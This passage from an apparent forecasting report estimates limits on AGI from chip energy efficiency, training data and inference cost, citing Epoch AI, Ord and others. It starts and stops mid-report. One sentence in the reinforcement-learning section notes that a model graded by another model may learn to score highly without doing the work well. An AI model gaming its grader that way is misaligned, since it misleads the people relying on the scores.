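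If energy efficiency grew 40% a year from the H100's release in late 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling in about 2038. At 26% a year, they would reach it in the mid-2040s. If the ceiling is at the low end of the estimate, 40% growth would reach it in late 2033. The ceiling is therefore more likely to constrain AI after 2036 than before, although improvement would probably slow well before chips reached it.

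A single-author preprint, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), offers doubtful evidence that gains in chip efficiency are already slowing. Sharma calculates that Nvidia's new Rubin chip performs fewer 4-bit operations per joule than its predecessor, Blackwell, because the power each chip draws has roughly doubled. But the calculation has Blackwell's efficiency rising tenfold between 16-bit and 4-bit operations, and halving the precision twice would normally raise it only about fourfold. With the usual fourfold gain, Rubin would be about 1.6 times as efficient as Blackwell. Sharma also notes that Rubin's faster memory and links save energy elsewhere in the system.

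If chips reached the central ceiling, and cooling and other overheads shrank in proportion, the 2e29 FLOP run would need about 0.26 GW. A 10 GW supply could then support a 16-bit run of nearly 8e30 FLOP in 180 days. That is close to the center of the estimated requirement for AGI, but less than a thousandth of the top of the range.

### The Landauer limit

A more basic limit is Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to cap his estimates for the brain. It applies to any computer that erases information, whatever it is made of. Erasing one bit releases at least

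E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9e-21 joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5e20 erasures.

That figure is a count of bits, and one FLOP involves many of them, so comparing it with a chip's FLOP per joule greatly exaggerates the room for improvement. Suppose a 4-bit operation takes 30 switches, the lowest number Ho and colleagues consider, and each releases only the minimum heat. The limit is then about 1.2e19 operations per joule, about 2,500 times the CMOS ceiling. Much of the gap arises because a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold its state reliably against random thermal motion. The wires need energy as well.

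The Landauer limit will not constrain AI by 2036, because engineers will reach the limits of transistors and wires long before they reach it. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory use less energy than the Landauer limit, but Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate.

### How the brain compares

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it achieves 5e13 FLOP per joule, 35 times as many as an H100. This ratio depends almost entirely on how much computation the brain does, and Carlsmith's plausible range for that spans a factor of 10,000.

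| Brain's FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP per joule | Brain compared with an H100 | CMOS ceiling compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 5e11 | 0.35x | 580x |
| 1e15 | 5e13 | 35x | 6x |
| 1e17 | 5e15 | 3,500x | 0.06x |

The H100 is already nearly three times as efficient as the brain at the low end, but at the high end chips made with present transistor technology would never match the brain. The comparison overstates the H100's efficiency because it uses the chip's peak speed and counts only its own 700 watts. At 40% utilization and the 1,700 watts the chip draws as part of a data center, the central ratio rises from 35 to about 210.

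Training takes so much energy mainly because it requires far more operations than a person's brain performs while growing up. A brain uses about 5 MWh in 30 years. The example run in 2030 would use 57 TWh, about 11 million times as much. Chips do less work per joule than the brain, which accounts for a factor of about 50. The larger number of operations accounts for the remaining factor of about 200,000. Better learning methods could therefore save much more energy than better chips.

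### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that machines more intelligent than people would need more power than any country has. They put the argument as an equation:

power = power of one brain × f × G × s

Here f is the number of times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of people the machine must outthink, and s is the margin by which it must do so. The estimate uses 12 watts for the brain, 2.7e13 for f, 8 billion for G, and 3 for s, where the value of s is based on the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees. The result is 7.8e24 watts. Even if the machine has to outthink only one person, it needs 9.7e14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

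The conclusion depends on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kW, and simulating one second of their activity took more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to a human brain, which gives 2.7 GW, and then multiply by 30,000 to estimate the power needed to run the simulation in real time.

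The calculation contains an arithmetical error. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives about 2.2e8, not the stated 9e8, so f should be about 7e12. Correcting the error cuts the answer by a factor of four, which is far too little to make a machine built this way feasible.

The argument therefore holds for detailed brain simulation. Simulating one human brain in real time at this level of detail would take about 8e13 watts, four times the power humanity gets from all energy sources. Even if chips reached the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit, it would take about 400 GW. Anyone who expects AGI by 2036 from simulating the brain's biology in this detail needs to answer Stiefel and Coggan's argument.

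The argument is much weaker when extended from brain simulation to all machine intelligence. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They measure that amount by the computation needed for the simulation, about 4e23 FLOP for each second of brain activity. Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP per second.

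Landauer's principle points the same way. Twenty watts can pay for at most about 7e21 bit erasures a second, so if the brain computes by erasing bits, it cannot be doing anything close to 4e23 operations. The simulation must be spending most of its effort on chemistry and electricity that a machine could do without. (The limit would not apply in this form if much of the brain's computation were reversible, but nobody has shown that it is.)

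Current AI systems are also evidence against the premise. By 2026, the best models could complete half of METR's software tasks that take an expert 16 hours, without simulating biological neurons. Stiefel and Coggan do not count success in limited domains as intelligence, and software is a limited domain. Their position would be stronger if they named a task that a machine should be unable to do without brain-scale simulation.

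The same equation gives very different answers if Carlsmith's central estimate replaces the simulation. One H100 at 700 watts matches one brain, and a machine three times as capable needs about 2 kW. Matching all 8 billion human brains would take 5.6 TW, nearly five times American generating capacity. So with today's chips, energy rules out replacing everyone's thinking at once, but not AGI.

### New kinds of hardware

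In current chips, moving data uses far more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (1.5e-13 joules) for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 femtojoules for fetching a single bit from external memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips compensate by using each number many times after fetching it, but much of the possible improvement would come from moving data shorter distances.

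The changes nearest to market do this without replacing the transistor. Photonic links carry data between chips as light instead of electrical signals. According to the IEA, manufacturers have begun producing switches with built-in optics to connect server racks, and expect to connect individual chips this way from about 2027 or 2028. Stacking memory directly on top of processors shortens the distance data travels, though stacked chips are harder to make and to cool. Both could be widespread well before 2036. How much energy they would save across a whole data center is uncertain. Part of the saving may be what keeps efficiency rising at 30–40% a year, so adding it to that trend would risk counting it twice.

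Other designs depart further from current chips. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and synapses, analog chips compute with continuous electrical quantities instead of digital values, and in-memory designs do arithmetic where the data is stored. Ho and colleagues' ceiling does not apply to analog or in-memory computing, or to optical links, so success in any of these could change the limit. Stiefel and Coggan look further still, to computers made from organic molecules or living cells.

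The brain shows that very efficient computation is possible, but not that engineers can build hardware that efficient within ten years. For a new design to affect a training run in 2035, factories would have to be making millions of the chips by about 2033. Given the lead time for a new chip factory, investors would need convincing results by about 2028 or 2029, unless existing factories could make the chips. The design would also have to train the kinds of models developers want, or come with an equally effective learning method.

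Photonic links and stacked memory can arrive within the decade because they improve systems that developers already use. Neuromorphic and analog chips are more likely to be used first for running trained models than for training them, because a small chip that does one fixed job is useful there and low precision does less harm. A forecast for training runs up to 2036 should give these chips little weight, and reversible or biological computers almost none.

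## Whether there is enough training data

A developer with enough money, chips and power could still run short of text to train on. How much a run needs depends on how the developer divides the compute between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best division used about 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. Combined with the formula for training compute, it gives

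tokens = √(20 ÷ 6 × training compute)

A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens for a model of 41 trillion parameters. That is about 55 times as much data as in the largest text datasets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024, which held about 15 trillion tokens. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs only ten times the data.

Developers often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more data than the rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the example run would need 1,800 trillion tokens.

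### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people. It puts the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find, at about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and roughly four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, it gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

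Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on the good text more than once, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by three to five. Middle values for both adjustments give about 100 trillion tokens of good text and an effective stock of about 400 trillion, half of what the example run needs. The 400 trillion already includes repetition, so multiplying it again for reuse would count repetition twice.

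Based on trends at the time, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole effective stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Such a run would take about 5e28 FLOP. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward by a year. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* finds that language datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach 400 trillion in a little over three years. Developers could still train on the same text after that, but they could no longer add fresh text as their compute grew.

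Private text could delay a shortage of training data by about a year and a half. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), according to Villalobos and colleagues. But using private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and competing companies own the data, so no single training run is likely to get all of it. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but the wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

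### Why sparse models may need more

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. A model is sparser when it uses a smaller share of its experts for each token.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained models of this kind with budgets of 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). At each budget, sparser models reached a lower error, and the best of them had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Only active parameters count toward training compute, so a model with fewer of them can train on more tokens within the same budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five compute budgets.

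Some argue from this that AI will hit a "data wall" sooner than the Chinchilla rule implies. On one reading of the 2025 results, the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times higher when one expert in eight is active, and six times higher when one in 32 is. The example run would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens in the first case and 2,000 trillion in the second, or 14 and 20 passes through the 100 trillion tokens of good text, instead of eight. The totals rise less than threefold and sixfold because the number of active parameters falls.

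Sparse models may also handle repeated data worse than ordinary "dense" models do. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more on it, meaning that they learn the training text too closely and do worse on new text. But with enough dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, sparse models could outperform dense ones even when the data repeated 64 times.

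Data is a weaker limit than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes unlimited fresh text. A developer short of text can choose a denser model instead, so the shortage mainly limits how much of sparse models' compute savings the developer can use. A denser model may be the better choice, since *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that denser models preserve reasoning ability better when data is limited. The ratios in the calculation also come from runs at least 200 million times smaller than the example, so they may not hold at that scale.

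### Repeating data

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models trained on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Further passes added less, and the decline was slower for models with more training tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to an average of half the value of fresh ones after about

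2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

This gives five or six passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter, slightly more than the four to five they measured, and about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

The example run would need eight passes through 100 trillion tokens. By then, the repeated tokens would be worth less than half as much as fresh ones on average, so the run's 820 trillion tokens would be equivalent to at most 460 trillion fresh ones. Chai and Xiong also predict that, for a fixed amount of text, the error stops falling after about eight passes and more compute then makes the model worse. If that held at scale, 100 trillion tokens would support a run of up to about 9e28 FLOP. This is a long extrapolation from their largest model, which had 2 billion parameters, 20,000 times fewer than the example's.

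Developers with spare compute can do better than simple repetition. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition with larger models, stronger measures against overfitting, and ensembles, which pool the predictions of several separately trained models. With unlimited compute, this combination would match the baseline with 5.17 times less data, though the test used only 200 million tokens. A developer with a fixed budget of 2e29 FLOP would gain less.

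### Images and video

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. An efficient encoder might turn each image or second of video into the equivalent of 22 text tokens, which would add roughly 400 trillion tokens to the stock. Together with 400 trillion tokens of text, this is almost exactly what the example run needs.

The number of tokens in images and video depends heavily on the encoder. Some models have used 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same images and video would come to about 20,000 trillion tokens without containing any more information. This is one reason estimates differ so much. Villalobos and colleagues count 1,650 trillion tokens of images and video but doubt that these can prevent a bottleneck, while Epoch AI later wrote that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more.

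Visual data should help with visual tasks, such as operating a computer through its screen or assembling the model car in Metaculus's definition of AGI. Speech in videos also provides more text. But there is little research on whether training on video makes a model better at law or accounting, so it is safer for a forecast of AGI to count visual tokens at less than their full value.

### Synthetic text

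Models can also write training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or tens of trillions a year. Epoch AI reports that the leading models of 2025 are widely believed to have relied heavily on synthetic data.

If a model trains on raw output from earlier models, errors can build up and the text can become more uniform with each generation, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the risk. But to learn something new, the next model needs better text than its predecessor would normally write. One way to produce it is to let the older model reason at length before it answers.

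Epoch AI estimated the compute needed to generate synthetic data, assuming that ten times the inference compute improves a model's output as much as ten times the training compute would. Suppose the generator took 2e28 FLOP to train, a tenth of the example run. By the Chinchilla rule, it has about 13 trillion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating 820 trillion tokens takes 2.1e28 FLOP, and using ten times as much compute for reasoning raises this to 2.1e29. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it. If half the data were synthetic, generating it would add about half to the compute needed for training alone.

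This would be affordable, but in 2024 Epoch AI had not seen the method work at scale for the initial stage of training. Extra reasoning helps only if it improves the text, and the benefit may level off without a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Training on tasks with automatic checks

Software can reliably check the results of some tasks. It can run tests on code, and proof checkers such as Lean can confirm each step of a mathematical proof. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts such tasks many times, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The tasks and the software around them are called environments.

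This method needs very little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at those problems. Most of the cost shifts from collecting data to computing. In an extreme case, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used roughly 100 times as much compute to generate the games as to train the network on them.

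Results from 2026 suggest that training in environments can produce substantial abilities in suitable fields. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Software can check much of this work. However, the developers have not disclosed how much this training contributed to the results.

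There is some evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way beat their original versions when each had one attempt at a problem, but lost to them when each had many. If that is generally true, the initial training text still limits what a model can do. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a low limit, but they don't rule out a higher one.

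The method is least suited to work that a program can't grade, such as a legal strategy or a decision about whom to hire. A second model can grade it instead, but the first may learn to get high scores without doing the work well. Long real-world projects also give slow feedback. If the outcome takes 30 days to appear, a 180-day run allows only six rounds of learning from results, however many projects run in parallel. Simulations can shorten the wait for software, but nobody has a faithful simulation of a company or a clinical trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes much of this hard-to-grade or slow work. OpenAI's automated researcher would depend less on such work, because many machine-learning experiments give a measurable result within hours or days.

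### How forecasters treat data

Some forecasters treat data as a cap on useful training compute. Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study put the cap at 8e28 FLOP for text alone. That is close to Villalobos and colleagues' 5e28 FLOP, but Epoch AI's figure counts the whole indexed web once, without filtering. The study's full range, which also counts images and video, is 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

Others apply a penalty, so compute beyond the supply of fresh text still helps, but less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual formula, in which the value of each further pass decays exponentially, so the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling. Eight passes through 100 trillion tokens are worth about 430 trillion fresh tokens if the ceiling is five times the unique text, and about 660 trillion if it is 15 times. Near the best balance of model size and data,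 halving the effective tokens hurts performance about as much as halving the compute. The formula overstates the value of heavy repetition, since about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single pass through the same text.

A third group, Genewein and colleagues, leaves data out of its projection of effective compute, which uses only hardware, spending and algorithms. They argue that models may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

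The table applies these choices to the example run. The last column shows the result if the run takes place in 2030 and algorithms improve threefold a year until then. Part of that improvement comes from better data, so a data shortage could slow it too.

| Treatment of data | Useful compute (FLOP) | Equivalent with 2026 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, public text only | 5e28 | 4e30 |
| Cap, text plus 400 trillion visual tokens | 1.9e29 | 1.5e31 |
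| Penalty for eight passes through the text | 1.1e29 to 1.6e29 | 9e30 to 1.3e31 |
| All data synthetic, generated within the 2e29 budget | 1e29 | 8e30 |
| No limit | 2e29 | 1.6e31 |

For a run of this size, a penalty for limited data is the most reasonable choice. A cap based on public text leaves out substitutes that developers already use, while ignoring data limits means assuming that these substitutes cost nothing and work equally well in every field. The choice changes the result by at most a factor of four, equal to about 15 months of algorithmic progress at the assumed rate.

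The limit on data matters far more for a run of 1e31 FLOP, which needs about 5,800 trillion tokens, or 58 passes through the good public text. If data capped useful compute at 5e28 FLOP, only 0.5% of the run's compute would be useful. Repeating the text could not make up the difference, and adding images and video would be enough only under Epoch AI's more generous assumptions. If AGI needs a run that large, its timing will depend heavily on whether synthetic data and reinforcement learning work well outside mathematics and software.

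## What AGI would cost to run

A laboratory can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it must pay for every hour the finished model runs. AGI could therefore exist for years while costing more than the people it might replace. It could also be cheap but scarce if there were too few chips to run it on.

### The hourly cost of an AI worker

The number of AI workers a set of chips can run is the number of tokens the chips can process each second, divided by the number one worker needs. *Counting AGIs* opens with a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies of it. Training takes three times as much computation per token as running, so the training chips can process

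tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ length of the run in seconds

The 2e29 FLOP training run processes 830 trillion tokens in 180 days, or about 53 million a second. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so the same chips could generate 160 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users will accept, the chips could run 4.6 million copies at once.

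But agents read much more than they write. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a chip benchmark from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to its *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so the system can reuse stored results instead of processing it again. In an illustrative session, 92.6% of the input was reused this way. At that rate, the median request contains about 10,500 new input tokens, or 24 for every output token. A worker that writes 35 tokens a second then processes about 875 new input and output tokens a second, and the same chips can run only about 180,000 copies.

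Each copy would occupy 175 H100-equivalents. At New Carlisle's prices, an H100-equivalent costs about $11,000 a year, or $1.25 an hour, so each copy would cost about $220 an hour to run.

The prices developers charge suggest a higher figure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that $300 spent on agent work buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. At 35 tokens a second, Claude would cost $7.60 an hour and Kimi $1.50. Kimi has 32 billion active parameters, and the model from the example run would have 1,250 times as many. If the price rose in proportion, that model would cost $1,900 an hour.

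If chips improved by 49% a year for four years, the two cost estimates for the example model would fall to $45 and $380. The Forecasting Research Institute's limit is $300 for work that a human would do for $60, so in 2030 the model would meet the limit under the lower estimate but not under the higher one.

Overtraining would reduce the cost. At 100 tokens per parameter, the model would have 18 trillion parameters instead of 40 trillion, and each token would cost less than half as much. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one's answers.

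An AI may also do more than an hour of human thinking in an hour. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, treats 10 words a second as human thinking speed, and 35 tokens is about 26 words. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed with 6% of its compute. This forecast depends on large gains in algorithms and on specialized chips.

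Estimates of the number of AI workers vary widely with the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated 7 million, but only about 100,000 if each worker needs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Epoch AI cautioned that even 7 million digital workers would not mean 7 million lost jobs, because AI systems could not yet do everything people do.

### What the chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce

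In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce. It counted the 3.4 million chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72. The estimate depends on the difference between reading tokens and writing them.

A model processes all the input tokens of a request in parallel. The rack loads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes far longer than the loading. An 8,000-token request takes about 1 millisecond of a rack's computing time.

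Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves out of memory, limits how fast a model can write. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the rack has to load all the parameters again, along with stored information about each user's text (the KV cache). Kimi's parameters take up 500 GB at 4-bit precision, and a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips can move 576 TB a second, so loading them takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, however many users share the rack. Over those 1,000 tokens, loading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

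Operators use the spare computing time during writing to read the next requests. The time for a batch of B users, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, is then the larger of

- computation: 1.5 × B milliseconds;
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

With 100 users, the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second, limited by the time it takes to read data from memory. With 869 users, memory reads and computation take the same time, and output reaches about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding more users doesn't increase output further, because computation is then the limit.

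Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. It then compared its estimates with 111 real test runs. The comparison suggested that chips achieve about 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. Those figures lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. The table shows the results for all the Blackwell chips.

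| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Long requests reduce output because the model compares each token with more text and loads larger caches. Epoch AI treats each request as separate, but real agents reuse most of their input. The AgentX session has roughly as much new input per output token as the middle row but as much text to keep in memory as the bottom row, so coding agents probably fall between those two rows.

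The 14 million to 570 million streams do not equal the same number of AGIs, because Kimi K2.6 is only about level with GPT-5, released in August 2025, on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. One worker may also need several streams at once, since 44% of the AgentX sessions used subagents, which are extra copies of the model that handle part of a task.

If an AGI took as little compute to run as Kimi, the chips sold by 2025 could support a workforce the size of a large country's. The same chips could run only about 460,000 streams of an AGI with the example run's 40 trillion active parameters (the top row divided by 1,250). At 4-bit precision, those parameters alone would fill 20 TB, more than the 13.4 TB of memory in a GB200 rack.

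In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time, or billions running efficient open models. Since an agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a person works 40, the frontier-model agents could work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million people.

### Supply and demand

Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. The chips' total computing speed is growing at that rate and their total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits the growth of inference capacity.

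Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year. So has the total for all providers, which the research newsletter Exponential View estimates at about 5 billion a second, including input tokens.

Epoch AI also extrapolated from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers said they used AI daily. If that share of the world's about 30 million software engineers used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

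The Blackwell chips could supply 6 billion for requests of medium length, which is 1.5 to 30 times demand. If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.9-fold a year, and demand would catch up in five months to three years. Using the other 60% of the world's computing power would delay that by about ten months, but much of it is in use for training and other work.

Later evidence on supply is more favorable. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. If capacity kept growing at that rate and demand grew tenfold a year, demand would outgrow capacity by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. But more and faster memory probably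 accounts for much of the growth in capacity, and memory makers were effectively sold out in May 2026.

The comparison overstates the shortage because supply growth is calculated for one model at a fixed size, while the tenfold growth in tokens came partly from greater efficiency, as prices fell and developers served more requests with small models. Epoch AI acknowledges this and expects a crunch to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours.

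Demand from the heaviest users is growing even faster. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. That rate cannot last long, since a year of it would multiply the value by about 4,000.

### Ord's argument about rising costs

METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete, but not how much completing it costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it plausible that the cost of the best results has been rising exponentially, as the time horizons have. Over the seven years METR's data cover, he says, models' parameter counts have grown 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains have offset some of the resulting increase in cost.

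The cost of AI relative to human labor depends on how fast its cost per task grows with task length. If the tasks AI can do become three times longer each year and the cost per task also triples, AI remains the same fraction of the price of human labor. If the cost grows faster, AI becomes less competitive as it takes on longer tasks.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains, is a poor substitute for pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right. Reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, so customers pay for that reasoning each time they use the model.

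His main figures come from two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training.

Reinforcement learning was also cheap to scale at first because it was a small part of total training compute. Once it accounts for about half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

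Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that the first model to solve a harder class of task usually needs expensive reasoning, but it argues that the cost then falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year.

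It also treats the figure of 10,000 as weakly supported, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and there are few data points. In another study, a better reinforcement learning algorithm gave more than twice the slope of an older one, although at a much smaller scale.

### Larger tasks or more spending per task

Whether costs are outpacing capability depends on why costs are rising. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cost increases that come from using more compute on the same task from those that come from completing larger tasks. A week of an engineer's work also costs more than an hour of it, so increases that come from larger tasks do not make AI less competitive.

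Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the horizons have lengthened. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, a 16-hour task costs $960 for the person and about $29 for the AI. If half the AI's attempts fail, each success costs about $58, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked.

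This is the ratio Ord's argument requires, and so far it counts against a general cost crisis. But these are software tasks with clear results, and a customer who has to review every attempt by hand might save little.

The position is worse for tasks well beyond the horizon. *Agent economics*, a rough model that its author later revised, combines the cost of inference with Ord's proposal that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional fixed length of work. The cost per success is then

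cost of one attempt × 2^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

On tasks five times as long as its horizon, an agent succeeds once in 32 attempts on average. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, a success costs 96%, and people are cheaper for longer tasks. A tenfold fall in the price of an attempt would raise this limit only from about five times the horizon to a little over eight, because each additional horizon of task length doubles the number of attempts needed. On this model, lower prices alone cannot turn a cheap but unreliable system into an affordable AGI.

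Cost no longer rises exponentially with task length if the agent can check its work along the way. Suppose it divides a task five horizons long into five parts and repeats any part that fails. Each part succeeds half the time and so takes two attempts on average, which makes the total cost twice that of one full attempt instead of 32 times. This works for software with good tests but less well for tasks such as writing a business plan, where early mistakes show up only at the end.

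### How quickly prices fall

Some estimates put the fall in prices at far more than 5 to 10 times a year. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed performance level falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. It later called this imperfect evidence, because the price of a token doesn't reflect how many tokens a reasoning model uses. Developers may also have trained small models on material close to the test questions, so a cheap model can match an older one on a benchmark without matching it on practical tasks.

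Competition also accounts for part of the decline in prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds much smaller price falls among models with open licenses. Any company can serve those models, so their prices should stay closer to the cost of running them. A developer that cuts its profit margin lowers the price without reducing the chips or electricity needed.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, using Epoch AI's results and archived prices. The cost of reaching a given score fell very fast for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software, but much of the progress in the highest scores required more expensive models. Ord and Epoch AI are therefore both partly right, since older abilities get cheaper while the newest remain expensive.

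Whether that matters for AGI depends on how people value ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending grows every year with one whose spending stays flat, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes if performance is measured on a scale with a maximum, such as 100% on a test, but the leader can stay ahead permanently on a measure with no maximum, such as time horizon.

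In one example, an engineer checks an agent's work every few hours and mainly wants each piece to be right. Cheap models will eventually satisfy this engineer. Another engineer wants to delegate the longest project possible and will keep paying for the largest model. A definition of AGI sets a fixed standard, so the price of meeting it should fall once a system has met it, but the price of having the best AI may not fall.

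Suppose the first AGI costs $3,000 an hour to run, ten times the Forecasting Research Institute's limit. It would meet the limit in 12 months if prices fell tenfold a year, or in 17 months if they fell fivefold a year. If only the chips improved, by 49% a year, it would take almost six years. The shorter times are more likely, because developers have strong reasons to shrink a model that works. But Epoch AI warns that the fall in prices could slow, since very small models may be unable to do general agent work however well developers train them.

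### Electricity for mass use

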